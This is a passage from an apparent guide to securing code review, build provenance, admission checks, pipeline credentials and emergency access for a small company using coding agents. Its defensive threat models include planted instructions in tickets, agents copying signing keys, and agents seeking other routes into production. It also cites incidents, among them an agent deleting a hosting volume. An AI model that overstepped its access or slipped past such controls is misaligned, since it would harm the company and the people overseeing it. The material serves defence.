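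A low number of comments is a weaker sign, because a good change may need none and an AI reviewer may already have dealt with the obvious faults. A steady fall is more worrying. Human comments per thousand lines declined in the 224 organisations, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* treats as a possible sign of reduced attention. The count must exclude comments from bots, which wrote about half of all comments at the company that He and colleagues studied. A team should also track how often reviewers ask for changes or refuse them. If the shop's colleagues approved all of the last 300 pull requests from agents at the first attempt, either the agents' work was exceptionally good or the reviewers were approving it without checking it properly.

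More review comments aren't always better. InfoQ mentions one Claude Code pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and an AI reviewer that focused mostly on existing code. A person who opens such a thread in the morning may well approve the change without reading the comments.

Defects found only after release are the most direct evidence of how well review is working, but they arrive last. For each one, the team should work out which check could have caught it, as the Claude Code team does in its incident reviews. A wrong value that was plain in the code suggests that the reviewer hurried or that the grade was too low. The four-second cut-off would suggest that the reviewer lacked the necessary knowledge, and a second hurried reviewer would have missed it too. The shop can also compare how many faults reviewers find before release with how many customers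 find afterwards. If reviewers are finding fewer and customers more, the shop should have its agents open fewer pull requests until reviewers can read them properly.

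## Checking at deployment that only reviewed code runs

Reviewing the shared code doesn't guarantee that customers use the reviewed version, because anyone with permission to deploy can run a different program. At the shop, an engineer in a hurry might build and deploy the checkout service from her laptop, forgetting that her folder still contains an unfinished experiment. An agent running under her login, or an attacker who had stolen it, could also deploy unreviewed code. The code host would show nothing unusual, because none of them would have changed the main branch.

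SLSA lists real cases of the problem. An attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious version of a tool made by Codecov, a software-testing company, to the place where customers downloaded it. Another attacker published a version of The Great Suspender, a browser extension, that did not come from its supposed source code.

The shop should let only the pipeline deploy, but access settings alone are a weak guarantee of this. SLSA describes them as "almost impossible to get right and keep right", partly because people nearly always end up on the access lists. A ten-person company has fewer settings to get wrong, but a mistake could go unnoticed until somebody used it. Checking who is deploying also won't catch an authorised engineer's honest mistake. *Deploying Code*, a chapter of Google's book on secure systems, therefore recommends that production verify the software as well as the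 person deploying it.

### From reviewed commit to running program

The evidence for this check starts with the commit identifier. Git computes it from the contents of the whole repository at that point, so it identifies one exact version of the code. A build service fetches the reviewed commit directly from the repository, without accepting files from anyone's laptop. It builds the software on a machine isolated from other builds and from the engineers who requested the build. The result is usually a container image, a package that holds a program and the files it needs to run.

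The service then computes the image's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single byte. It writes the hash into the provenance, together with the repository, the commit, the build command and the other inputs, and signs the document with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the service signed the document and that nobody has edited it since. An attestation is a signed statement about a piece of software. Provenance is the attestation that describes the build, and other attestations can record that the image passed a security scan or a manual test.

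A policy states what a program must show before it may run in a particular place. When somebody asks production to start an image, the admission check goes through three steps, according to Spradlin and colleagues:

1. It verifies the signature on the provenance.
2. It computes the image's hash and compares it with the one in the provenance, so that nobody can attach good provenance to a bad image.
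3. It compares the remaining fields with the policy.

An image that passes receives its service identity, the account it uses to open the orders database or call other services.

A simpler design would have the build service sign every image and let production accept any image with that signature. This blocks images built on a laptop but doesn't show whether the service took the code from the right repository. A company could use a different key for each repository, but it would then have to trust the build service to choose the right key every time. With provenance, one key is enough, because the policy for checkout can name checkout's repository.

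### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google has published the most detailed account of a system like this. Borg is the software that decides which of Google's machines run which programs, and Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) checks those programs before they start. Google announced BAB in December 2019. The description below follows Google's technical paper, last updated in May 2024, so some details may have changed. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) confirms that Google still depends on the check and now starts more than four billion containers (running copies of images) a week, but it adds little about how BAB works.

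Google's process has four mandatory steps by default. The first is code review by at least one engineer other than the author, with approval from the owners of the system. The second is a verifiable build, in which a locked-down build system produces signed provenance. The third is containerised deployment, in which the system packages the program as an image and submits it to Borg as a job, with a configuration that lists the images, settings and command-line options. The fourth is service-based identity, in which each job runs as a particular service and only the employees responsible for that service can start or change its jobs.

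Every service on Borg must have its own BAB policy, and changing the policy is a code change that needs review. Under the default policy, Google must be able to trace the image back to readable source code, which it keeps for at least 18 months. The code must come from a specified location in the shared repository, which generally means that somebody reviewed it. The configuration must also have been reviewed and submitted, so nobody can change an option on the command line when starting the job.

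The policy is attached to the identity rather than the program, so the same code can run under a lenient policy in a test and a strict one in production.

Borg Prime, the central controller, applies the policy and issues the certificates that jobs use to prove their identity to one another. When a job arrives, Borg Prime checks it with BAB. If the job fails the check, Borg Prime neither starts it nor issues a certificate, even when the person or program asking is authorised to deploy. Withholding the certificate matters because other services grant access based on identity. A rogue copy of checkout running elsewhere could not prove to the orders database that it was checkout.

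In its 2019 announcement, Google called this a move from job identity to code identity. Under job identity, allowing checkout to read orders means trusting everyone who can start a program under checkout's name. Code identity instead ties the permission to a specific piece of reviewed code. An agent that has acquired an engineer's deployment rights can then choose when checkout starts but can't change what it does. Google designed BAB to guard against employees acting alone, but like other access limits, it works whatever the cause of a bad request.

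### One policy, three attempts

Suppose the shop sets the payment timeout to 3.5 seconds. Checkout receives this value as a start-up setting from a file in the repository, and the shop's policy is modeled on Google's default. The table shows what the check reads for each of three requests.

| Field | What the policy requires | Build from the reviewed commit | Same code built on a laptop | Reviewed build with a changed setting |
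|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the provenance | Made with the build service's key | Valid | **Missing** | Valid |
| Hash of the image | Same as in the provenance | Same | Nothing to compare | Same |
| Source repository | The shop's checkout repository | Correct | Unproven | Correct |
| Commit | On the protected main branch | Correct | Unproven | Correct |
| Build instructions | The file in that commit, with no extra options | Correct | Unproven | Correct |
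| Start-up settings | The reviewed file | 3.5 seconds, from the file | 3.5 seconds, from the file | **5 seconds, typed into the request** |
| Result | | **Accepted** | **Refused** | **Refused** |

The laptop build may contain exactly the code that reviewers approved, but there is no evidence of that for the check to verify. The engineer could write her own provenance, but its signature would fail because she doesn't have the build service's key. She could attach the provenance from the official build, but two builds of the same code often differ slightly, for instance in a recorded date, and then their hashes differ too. If her image matched the official one byte for byte, the check would accept it, which would be harmless because she would be running the official software.

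In the last request, an agent asks for the approved image but adds a setting that raises the timeout to five seconds. Customers would again run into the web server's four-second cut-off. A check of the image alone would approve this request, which is why Google also verifies configuration.

Someone can also add an unauthorised setting earlier, when starting the build. Spradlin and colleagues cite a compiler option that can completely change a program's behaviour without changing its source. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* describes the same method and has the verifier reject any unexpected build input.

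The shop's policy has two weaknesses. First, it accepts last year's checkout build, which reviewers approved and the build service signed, even if researchers have since found a security hole in it. Spradlin and colleagues suggest requiring a recent version or a recent security scan. The age limit must still allow rollbacks, so a shop that releases weekly might accept builds up to a month old.

Second, build provenance names the commit but not the people who approved it. The policy treats a commit's presence on main as evidence of review, which is unreliable if an administrator has temporarily turned off the review rules. SLSA's source track offers better evidence. The code host signs a summary for each commit that states which source level the commit met, and the company can add its own properties, such as "the security team approved this". The admission check can look up the summary by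 commit identifier and reject a commit that lacks the required review.

### How far to trust the provenance

Google wrote many of BAB's ideas into SLSA so other organisations could use them. SLSA's Build track grades builds by how hard their provenance is to fake.

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Provenance exists, possibly unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from a commit missing from the official repository |
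| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from build steps | Tampering during the build |

SLSA calls Level 1 "trivial to bypass or forge", but it is still worth having because it would catch the engineer who forgot about her unfinished experiment. At Level 2, cheating requires a deliberate attack, though the attack may still be easy. At Level 3, faking the provenance requires exploiting a vulnerability in the platform.

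Coding agents are a good reason to use Level 3. Build steps are commands in a file that an agent can edit on its own branch. Teams usually run the tests on a branch before anyone reviews it, so a new build step may run before a person has seen it. If that step can access the signing key, an agent acting on a planted instruction could copy the key and later sign anything. Spradlin and colleagues avoid this by splitting the build service in two. A trusted part fetches the code and signs the result, while the build commands run in a separate environment without the key. Instead of building this itself, the shop can choose a hosted platform that already meets Level 3.

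The platform's own claim isn't enough, however. Under SLSA, each verifier keeps a list of the builders it recognises and the highest level it trusts each one to reach. A cautious customer may trust a builder only to Level 2 even if it is advertised as Level 3. Even Level 3 doesn't protect against a malicious administrator of the platform, so the list should be short.

A company that distrusts every builder could rebuild the software itself and compare the results. Spradlin and colleagues consider this impractical at deployment, because a build takes minutes or hours and the decision often has to happen within milliseconds. Some open-source projects, such as Debian, instead have several independent parties rebuild each package in advance and publish their results.

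### Block's check on Kubernetes

Most companies don't have Borg, but many use Kubernetes, an open-source system that does a similar job. By default, Kubernetes fetches and starts an image by name without checking who built it. But a company can install an admission controller, a program that can reject each request before it takes effect. The requests pass through the cluster's control plane, the central part that assigns work to machines. Spradlin and colleagues advise configuring those machines to take work only from the control plane, because otherwise an attacker could send work directly to a machine and avoid the check.

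Block, the financial technology company behind Square, explains in *Kube-Policies BinauthZ* how it added an image check to its existing admission controller. The check applies to pods, the groups of containers that Kubernetes runs together. Many other kinds of request, each with its own format, eventually create pods, so checking the pods avoids having to handle every format separately.

When a request arrives, the controller lists the images in the pod. For each one, it finds the rule for the registry (the store that holds the image), fetches the signature and verifies it with a key held in Amazon's key-management service. If verification succeeds, the result includes the repository, commit, branch, build system and build time. These details must also satisfy the company's policy, which can, for example, require an approved build system.

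The check has ten seconds to verify all the images in a request, and if it runs out of time, Kubernetes normally refuses the request. To stay within the limit, Block verifies the images in parallel and caches results for up to an hour. It caches the result when an image has no signature, since that won't change by itself, but not when the registry is briefly unavailable. Otherwise, a momentary network fault could block a valid image for an hour.

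A remembered result can become wrong if it is stored under an image's tag, such as "checkout:latest", because the owner can later move the tag to a different image. If somebody moves the tag after the check approves it, the cluster may start an image that the check never examined. A hash always refers to the same image, and Block's published example uses one. The shop's policy should reject all tags.

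Block tests the check with specially signed images and an unsigned one. The controller must admit an image signed with the right key and carrying the right build details. It must refuse an image signed with another build system's key, an image signed with the right key but whose build details name the wrong build system, and an unsigned image from an otherwise trusted registry.

The shop would need to add the request with the changed timeout, because Block's image check doesn't cover start-up settings. Other rules in the same controller restrict dangerous settings, such as running a container as an administrator, but a five-second timeout breaks none of them. Spradlin and colleagues suggest letting the deployment process apply only configuration files that have passed review. That protects the timeout as long as nobody else can submit requests to the cluster, so the shop would again be relying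 on access settings. The shop could protect the timeout more reliably by signing the reviewed configuration file and having the admission check compare the request with it.

Block decided against buying a product because a second admission controller would have been another component whose failure could stop every deployment, and the vendor's price would have risen with each machine. Those reasons matter less for a company that has no controller yet. Google Cloud, for instance, offers customers a public version of Binary Authorization that can check which build system produced an image, whether the image complies with a vulnerability policy, and whether it meets the criteria for moving to the next environment. A team of ten would probably do better to use a product like this than to maintain its own plugin.

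### Introducing the check without stopping releases

An admission check that wrongly refuses software can cause an outage. Square's *Kube-Policies*, an earlier account of Block's controller, describes how the company phased in its rules before it added the image check. Each rule at first only logged its decisions, then warned developers about what they would have to fix, and finally refused requests. At each step, the company applied the rule in development and staging before production.

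Square worried most that the controller would reject something the cluster needs to run. If a rule rejects an update to the networking software, the whole cluster may become unusable. A bad rule could also cause an outage and then block the rollback that would end it. Block therefore keeps a list of critical components that skip all the rules and a list of operators who can bypass the rules for urgent repairs. When the controller fails, Block also lets requests through in the parts of the cluster reserved for system software.

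These exceptions keep the cluster running, but each belongs in the inventory of direct routes. Block's ordinary exceptions identify a container by its name and its section of the cluster. Anyone who can start containers in that section might be able to use the exception by giving a container the matching name, so the shop should keep agents out of any section that has an exception.

Exceptions were also slow to get. A developer filed a ticket and waited for Block's security team to open a pull request, which needed approval from two teams for every environment and then a staged release. Square admits this was inconvenient. Slow exceptions also weaken security, because people who wait days for a narrow exception will ask for a broad one next time.

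Google also began by only monitoring. Lees and Chuvakin report that this revealed problems such as outdated software, but the operations team then spent more time fixing them than preventing new ones. For new projects, Google now usually enforces its policies almost immediately, after a brief trial to confirm the rules are correct. This fits Block's experience, since a new project has no old images for the rule to break. The shop could enforce the check on new services from their first day and monitor checkout for a few weeks first. Lees and Chuvakin recommend starting with one rule, that production accepts only images signed by the trusted build system, and adding requirements such as security scans later.

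Google's build system originally stored provenance in a database, and the check looked it up by the file's hash. Many different builds can produce an identical file, such as an empty one, and each build added another record under the same hash. Spradlin and colleagues recall a file with 497,129 records, none of which met the policy. Searching them took far longer than the 100 milliseconds allowed, and the system couldn't show the engineer which record should have matched. They now advise sending the provenance along with the image, so there is only one record to check.

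Clear error messages matter even more when an agent is deploying. An agent can't tell from "Does not meet policy" what to fix, and it may try other ways to get into production. Spradlin and colleagues recommend naming the mismatch and the possible fixes. For an image built from the wrong repository, they mention rebuilding from the right one or changing the policy to allow the wrong one. The shop should leave the policy change out of any message that agents will read. An agent trying to complete the deployment may well propose it, and a hurried reviewer could approve it.

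### Checking software that is already running

Software that passed the check last month may not pass today, for example because the organization tightened its policy after finding a vulnerability in an old build. If the check runs only when software starts, containers that started before the change will keep running without being rechecked until somebody replaces them.

At Google, a BAB process checks running jobs against the current policies at least once a day. It also finds jobs started through the emergency override. If a job doesn't comply, BAB notifies the service's owners, who decide what to do.

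Spradlin and colleagues give further reasons for checking again. A request may have been allowed while the admission system was unavailable, because refusing everything would have caused an outage. A team may want to test a stricter policy on existing software before enforcing it. Investigators may need to know exactly what was running months earlier. All of this depends on good logs. On Borg, a job request refers to other records instead of including them, so Google had to combine three sets of logs to reconstruct what it had admitted.

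With a daily check, the wrong software can run for up to a day, and a program that copies customer data could do a lot of harm in that time. The shop has few enough containers to check them every few minutes. It shouldn't automatically stop every container that fails, because shutting down checkout over an expired scan would hurt customers more than the expired scan does. It could send an ordinary notification for an expired scan and page someone for an image the build service never signed.

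These repeated checks rely on the record of what started, so they may miss file edits that an engineer or agent makes from a command line inside a running container. Block's controller can make a container's main file system read-only, which prevents most such edits. Removing command-line access to running containers would prevent the rest.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Provenance shows where software came from but not whether it is safe, and SLSA explicitly leaves code quality out of its scope. The value of this evidence also depends on how well the code was reviewed. If a company's rules let changes merge unreviewed, as many did at the company He and colleagues studied, a deployment check that looks only for commits on main will accept them.

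An admission check also doesn't stop changes that don't start any software. The PocketOS agent deleted a volume by calling the hosting company's API, so there was no image to verify. Database queries, feature flag changes and edits to a configuration store that running programs read don't involve an image either. A team can bring some of these changes under the check by treating them as deployments. Spradlin and colleagues define a deployment as assigning any piece of data to an environment, and they suggest handling a storage bucket's access settings as reviewed configuration that only the deployment process can change.

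Outside packages are a larger gap, because they make up much of most programs. When Google imports open-source code, it verifies that the change is appropriate, for example that it is the latest version, but it says it often lacks the same review controls for every change the outside developers made. SLSA's levels don't help much here, since a program can reach Level 3 while every library inside it is at Level 0. This is deliberate, because if a program needed equally good libraries, it couldn't reach a level until every library, compiler and tool beneath it had done so first. SLSA also doesn't require the provenance to list every library.

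The shop can ask the publisher of its payment library for provenance. That would have helped with event-stream, a package with a small dependency that an attacker controlled. The attacker published a malicious version of the dependency without changing its public source. Provenance would not help if the publisher put the malicious code in the source. The company Block plans to use signed inventories of the components in each image to reject images that contain particular packages. This makes it quick to keep a bad package out of production once somebody has identified it, but until then images containing it pass the check.

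Google also exempts some work from the full check. Test and development jobs that have no access to sensitive data run under fewer controls. A service without such access may have a policy that only requires code to be traceable, or one that turns BAB off. In rare cases, other services can opt out of the check at deployment if they justify it. Google considers human review before deployment a poor fit for iterative development of machine-learning code and for high-frequency data analysis, and uses unspecified "alternative controls" there.

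The exemption exists because having a colleague approve every experiment would stop the work. An engineer at the shop who is developing a model to recommend products might run thirty variants in a day and throw most of them away, and an agent might run several hundred. The exemption is safe only if the identity that runs the experiments can't change live systems or read customer data. The second condition is hard to meet because a recommendation model learns from customers' orders, but the shop could give the experiments a copy of the orders without names, addresses or card details. The finished model still has to pass the ordinary check before customers see its recommendations, with provenance that records which code and data produced it.

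## Protecting the pipeline's own credentials and settings

After the shop removes production access from its engineers and agents, the pipeline's account can still change everything there. Anyone who can edit the pipeline's settings, run commands on its machines or read its stored passwords can therefore reach production directly. The admission check may not stop them, because a hijacked pipeline can produce software with a valid signature.

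In its roadmap for GitHub Actions, a service for running pipelines, GitHub (2026) writes that recent attacks have targeted the automation itself, not just the software it builds. It lists fairly ordinary weaknesses, such as jobs that run outsiders' code, credentials with too many permissions, and build machines that can connect to any address. A coding agent trying hard to finish a release could stumble on the same weaknesses.

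### Keeping unreviewed code away from the release job

A pipeline consists of jobs, which are lists of commands that run on a build machine. The shop has a test job that runs on every pull request and a release job that deploys merged code. An agent can edit the test job's steps, and the job runs before review, so the shop should assume that the test job could run any command.

The test job therefore needs its own machine, no production secrets, and permission only to read the code and report results. The machines GitHub rents out are new for each job. A company that runs its own machines should also replace them after each job. Otherwise, a program left behind by a test could still be there when the release starts.

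Jobs can also affect each other through shared storage. Many pipelines keep a cache of downloaded packages to save time. If a test job can write to the cache and the release job later loads it, unreviewed files can end up on the machine with the production credentials. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announced that jobs can now read the main branch's cache but not write to it if people without write access can trigger them. The shop could avoid the problem by running its release job without a cache, though the build would be slower.

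Secrets need more care with a company's own agents than with strangers. GitHub withholds them from an ordinary test job when the pull request comes from a stranger's copy of the repository. An agent usually pushes its branch to the company's own repository, so GitHub lets the test job read the repository's secrets, as it would for an employee's branch. The agent can then edit the job's instructions on its branch to use those secrets. The company can prevent this by moving production secrets into a GitHub environment, a named target such as "production" with its own secrets and access rules, and allowing only jobs that run on main to use it.

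An outsider's pull request can start a job that meets the shop's condition if the workflow uses GitHub's `pull_request_target` trigger. The trigger is meant for chores such as labelling outsiders' pull requests, and it gives the job the same trust as one that only colleagues can start, including access to secrets. Environment rules treat the job as running on the default branch, according to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025). Using the trigger is safe only if the job never runs the contributed code.

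GitHub's standard step for fetching code now blocks attempts to fetch an outsider's version in these jobs by default. GitHub (2026) says this block doesn't cover jobs that start from a comment, or scripts that fetch code some other way. From 2 December 2026, GitHub will block the trigger by default in public repositories. The shop doesn't need the trigger and can forbid it now.

### Build files and borrowed steps

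The release job takes its instructions from a workflow file in the repository, so a change to that file can change how the job uses the production credentials. The strict review the shop already requires for build files should also cover the admission policy and any script the release job runs. Scripts are easy to miss, but if the workflow file mainly runs `build.sh`, protecting only the workflow file achieves little.

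The shop can reduce the amount of sensitive code by splitting the work into two jobs. The first builds the image without production credentials. The second, which is much shorter, deploys the image without running anything from the repository. The second job's file should rarely change, so a reviewer is likely to notice when an agent proposes an edit to it.

Some settings, including secrets, are stored outside the repository's files. In its March roadmap, GitHub promised that write access to a repository would no longer include permission to manage its secrets. Until the shop confirms that this change applies to its repositories, it should assume that an agent able to push a branch could also replace a stored password.

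Most pipelines also use steps published by other people, which GitHub calls actions, for instance to log in to a cloud provider. A workflow usually refers to an action by a tag such as "v4", which the publisher can move to different code at any time. An attacker who takes over the action can point the tag to malicious code, which can then run immediately in every workflow that uses the tag. The team can avoid this by referring to the action by its exact commit, much as a lock file fixes the version of a package.

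Fixed versions have two drawbacks. First, a borrowed step may use other steps whose versions the team hasn't fixed. GitHub plans to add a lock section to workflow files that records all of these steps and stops the run if a fingerprint doesn't match. Second, fixed versions don't receive repairs automatically. Socket, a security firm, pointed out that when GitHub made its code-fetching step safer, workflows that used a tag such as "v4" were due to get the protection automatically, but those that used an exact commit had to be updated.

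The exact commit is still the better choice for a release job, provided somebody handles the updates. Dependabot can propose them. Since July 2026 it has waited by default until a new version is three days old before proposing it, which gives others time to discover a malicious one. GitHub exempts security updates from the delay.

### Who can start a release

An agent needs write access to push its branch, and by default everyone with write access can start workflows (GitHub, 2026). The shop's agent might therefore be able to start the release job manually. If it did this while trying to repair checkout, it could bring back an old, reviewed version with a known security hole.

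GitHub now lets companies set rules about which people and programs can start workflows, and which events can trigger them. The shop should restrict only manual starts, limiting them to a few maintainers, because barring the agent from every workflow would also stop the tests on its pull requests. It can also make the "production" environment wait for a named person's approval. But if every merge starts a release automatically, the colleague who approved the pull request has in effect approved the release, so a second approval for each ordinary change would mostly add delay.

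In May 2026, npm, the main store for JavaScript packages, introduced staged publishing, which separates the two powers more firmly. The pipeline can upload a new version, but users can't get it until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. This approval happens outside the pipeline, so it protects users even when an attacker controls the whole pipeline, as long as the maintainer checks the upload.

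### Exchanging an identity token for a cloud credential

A release job has to prove to the cloud provider that it may change production. Pipelines traditionally stored a permanent cloud password and presented it on every run. A thief who copied it could use it from anywhere until somebody noticed. OpenID Connect, a standard for proving identity with signed tokens, removes the need to store a password.

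Beforehand, the shop creates a role in its AWS account with permission to deploy checkout, and writes a trust rule that lists which jobs may use the role. A release then goes through the following steps, which GitHub's *OpenID Connect* describes in outline:

1. The release job starts on a fresh machine, in the "production" environment.
2. The job asks GitHub for an identity token. GitHub creates one for this job alone, stating its repository, branch, commit and environment and the account that started it, and signs the token.
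3. The job sends the token to AWS and names the role it wants.
4. AWS checks GitHub's signature, the expiry time and the intended recipient, so a token meant for another service won't work.
5. AWS compares the statements in the token with the trust rule and refuses the request if they don't match.
6. If they match, AWS returns a temporary credential for the role.
7. The job deploys checkout with the credential, and GitHub deletes the machine.

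In GitHub's sample, the identity token expires five minutes after GitHub issues it. On AWS, the cloud credential lasts for a fixed period, an hour by default, although GitHub describes it as valid only for the duration of the job. A credential from a ten-minute release can stay valid for 50 minutes after the job ends, so the shop may want to choose the 15-minute minimum.

Expiry limits how long a stolen credential works, but it doesn't stop malicious code inside the release job from using the credential immediately. In May 2026, attackers did roughly this to TanStack, a family of open-source web development libraries. They published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), and a short-lived token was among the things they misused. Most temporary credentials last well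 over six minutes, so the shop still has to keep unreviewed code out of the job.

Teams that adopt short-lived credentials also have to remove the permanent ones. Axios, a widely used JavaScript library, had adopted short-lived credentials for publishing, but its workflow still supplied a permanent npm token. After attackers compromised the library, VentureBeat explained that npm uses the permanent token when both are present. The maintainers therefore got almost no benefit from the short-lived credentials, even though they had done the harder part of the work.

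Attackers can get in through phishing as well as through long-lived credentials. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) found phishing to be the most common confirmed starting point, with five cases. It attributes several others to stolen long-lived credentials, but often marks the attribution as uncertain because the victims published so little. A maintainer who enters her login on a convincing fake website may give the attacker the power to change the trust rule itself.

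### Two trust rules compared

The rule in step 5 determines which jobs can make the exchange. AWS reads a field called the subject, which identifies the job. A rule that accepts `repo:shop/*` lets any job in any of the shop's repositories use the production role. BoostSecurity's *Weak GitHub OIDC Claim Verification* warns that anyone with write access to any one of those repositories can then run their own workflow and use the role.

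An engineer can easily create this rule by accident. AWS's *Create a role for OpenID Connect federation (console)* shows that the set-up form requires only the organisation's name. If the engineer leaves the repository and branch boxes empty, AWS fills them with wildcards. AWS does refuse a rule whose subject condition is missing or is only a wildcard, since jobs from other organisations could otherwise use the role.

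The narrow rule below accepts only the checkout repository, the main branch and the "production" environment.

| Job that asks for the production role | Any job in the organisation | Named repository, branch and environment |
|---|---|---|
| Release of checkout from main, after a colleague's approval | Accepted | Accepted |
| Test job on an agent's branch of checkout | **Accepted** | Refused |
| Nightly test of checkout on main, outside the "production" environment | **Accepted** | Refused |
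| Job in an abandoned experiment that a former contractor can still edit | **Accepted** | Refused |
| Release of checkout from main that an agent started by hand | **Accepted** | **Accepted**, unless the environment waits for a person |
| Job in another company's repository | Refused | Refused |

The abandoned experiment is probably the worst case, because nobody reviews changes there and the team may have forgotten the repository exists. The fifth row shows why the shop needs a restriction on manual starts as well as a trust rule.

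Requiring all three conditions used to be difficult. GitHub's default subject names the environment or the branch, but not both, so a rule that tested only the subject had to leave one out. *[Update] AWS STS now supports provider-specific claim validation* (Akaike, 2026) gives this combination as an example of a rule engineers struggled to write. Since February, AWS has been able to test other claims in GitHub's token separately (AWS, 2026). A team that prefers a simpler rule can name only the repository and environment, and let the environment's settings restrict the branch.

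If the shop renamed its GitHub organisation, a stranger could also register the old name and run jobs that match a rule still trusting that name. GitHub now adds permanent numbers to the subject, as in `repo:shop@123/checkout@456`, and a new owner of the name would have different numbers (GitHub, 2026). Repositories created after 15 July 2026 use this format automatically. Older ones keep the old format until their owners opt in, rename them or transfer them, so the shop has to turn on the new format for checkout and update the AWS rule to match.

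### Agents that work inside the pipeline

Companies also run agents as pipeline jobs, for instance to sort bug reports, review pull requests or explain failed tests. The agent then runs on a build machine, possibly with that job's permissions and secrets, and reads whatever arrives. Anyone can file a bug report in a public repository, so anyone can write instructions that the agent will read.

A private repository reduces this risk less than it seems to, because text from outsiders still gets in. Support staff copy customers' complaints into tickets, and update requests quote release notes written by outsiders. An agent that sorts the shop's tickets might therefore read the fake complaint about checkout.

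The shop can't rely on the agent to recognise every planted instruction, so it should give the agent too little access for a successful one to do much harm. The ticket-sorting agent doesn't need a command line, production secrets or permission to change code. It can read the ticket and return one word, and a separate program can check that the word is on a list of permitted labels and apply it. At worst, the fake complaint gets the wrong label. An AI reviewer is harder to restrict because its comments are free text, but it only needs permission to read code and post comments.

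The agent also needs a way to pay for its model, and teams often store a personal access token for this. GitHub now lets its Copilot command-line agent use the temporary token that every job receives, so a machine that handles strangers' text holds one less permanent secret. The team should still limit that token's permissions to the minimum the job needs.

### Cline, February 2026

Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, added a different agent to its pipeline in December 2025 to sort bug reports. Cline set it up so that any GitHub user could start it by filing a report, and the agent could run shell commands. Cline's post-mortem, *Unauthorized Cline CLI npm publish on February 17, 2026* (Rizwan, 2026), compares this setup to giving every GitHub user a command line on the build machine.

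The job had permission to read the code and edit bug reports, but not to change the repository. However, it shared a cache with the nightly release job, which held the credentials for publishing Cline to npm and two stores for editor extensions. The agent could therefore reach all three, although nobody could have learned that from its permissions.

Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on 1 January. Cline did not act until he made it public on 9 February, and then removed the agent within 30 minutes. It replaced the credentials for the two extension stores but deleted the wrong npm token. The management page showed no active tokens, so the team believed it had finished.

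On 17 February, somebody used the surviving token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source program. It was available for about eight hours, and Cline did not say how many people installed it. Cline stresses that the added program was legitimate and that no user data leaked, but the harm was small only because of what the intruder chose to publish. Cline checked every release since December on all its distribution channels and found no other unauthorised version.

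Cline has removed the sorting agent and stopped using caches in jobs that hold publishing credentials. It now publishes to npm only through short-lived credentials, and it tests cancelled credentials directly instead of trusting a management page. Any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no command-line access.

### Grafana Labs, May 2026

The TanStack attack hit Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, among other companies. On 11 May, malicious code ran on Grafana Labs' own build machines and leaked their credentials. The company replaced the ones it knew about but missed one belonging to a program called grafana-delivery-bot. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes what happened next.

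On 14 May, an intruder began using the bot's access and copied all the company's repositories, including private ones containing internal tools and business contact details. A ransom demand came the next day. The security team learned of it on 16 May, confirmed the intrusion that evening and within two hours suspended or replaced all the affected credentials it knew of. The company did not pay.

Grafana Labs found no unauthorised access to customers' production systems, and the security firm Mandiant supported its findings after a separate investigation. The company's claim that its code "was not altered" is too strong, because its own timeline records a first malicious commit on 14 May and the reversal of changes made by accounts linked to the intruder. Mandiant makes the narrower and more credible statement that it found no evidence of tampering in public organisations or in production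 repositories whose software reaches users.

The clean-up took far longer than the intrusion. Grafana Labs froze all non-critical code changes and deployments on 18 May and began to lift the freeze eight days later. Staff scanned 1,200 repositories, audited 280 GitHub applications and reviewed 2,300 pull requests in one critical repository alone. Each team had to finish the review and switch to a token broker, a service that issues short-lived credentials with narrow permissions, before its repository could leave the freeze. Grafana Labs has started moving archived repositories to a separate organisation where no pipeline jobs can run. This measure would deal with the abandoned experiment in the shop's table.

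The broker needs as much protection as the release job, because whoever controls it can issue credentials for every repository it serves. Short-lived credentials leave fewer secrets to replace after a leak, a step in which Cline and Grafana Labs each missed just one secret. The shop should keep a list of every secret that each job can read, with an owner for each secret. After cancelling a secret, its owner should try to log in with it to confirm that the provider refuses.

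## Handling emergencies and live operations

Suppose the shop's checkout stops taking payments at two in the morning. The fix is one line, but somebody has to wake a reviewer, run the tests and wait for a deliberately slow staged release while customers abandon their orders. The pipeline may be down too, perhaps because it runs in the same cloud account. Some faults also leave nothing useful in the logs, so an engineer has to examine the program while it runs. A pipeline-only rule needs exceptions for all these cases. Without them, engineers will probably keep an old password for emergencies, leaving a direct route to production that nobody monitors.

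Access controls can also prolong an outage. On 2 July 2019, a faulty firewall rule overloaded Cloudflare's machines worldwide and cut its traffic by about 80%. Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, recounts that engineers proposed switching the firewall off at 14:02 but couldn't do it until 14:07. Cloudflare guards its internal tools with its own login product, which was also down. Staff had rarely practised bypassing it, and some had lost their access because a security feature disables the credentials of people who seldom use the control panel. Disabling unused accounts is normally good practice, but it can also disable emergency accounts, which are rarely used.

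Cloudflare says security systems kept staff from the tools they needed in both of its late-2025 outages too. Only a handful of people could use the emergency routes, which reached few tools. By May 2026, Cloudflare had built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, and more than 200 people had practised using them in a drill on 7 April. More people can now act during an outage, but each backup is another way into production, so it belongs in the inventory of routes.

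### From read-only data to sealed keys

Most emergencies need far less than full access. The table orders the shop's options from narrowest to widest.

| Access | What it allows | Example at the shop | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only data | Viewing logs, measurements and settings | See that payments began to fail at 01:52 | Nobody, if the data contains no customer details |
| Fixed operation | One prepared action | Return checkout to its previous version | Nobody, if the action is easy to reverse |
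| Safe proxy | Commands on a permitted list | Restart one server, or delete a stuck order | A colleague, for risky commands |
| Temporary role membership | Everything one service's account can do | Repair damaged records in the orders database | A colleague, for each grant |
| Approved shell session | Any command on one machine | Examine a program that hangs without logging anything | A colleague, for each session |
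| Sealed lockout keys | Any command | Get back in when the approval system is down | Nobody |

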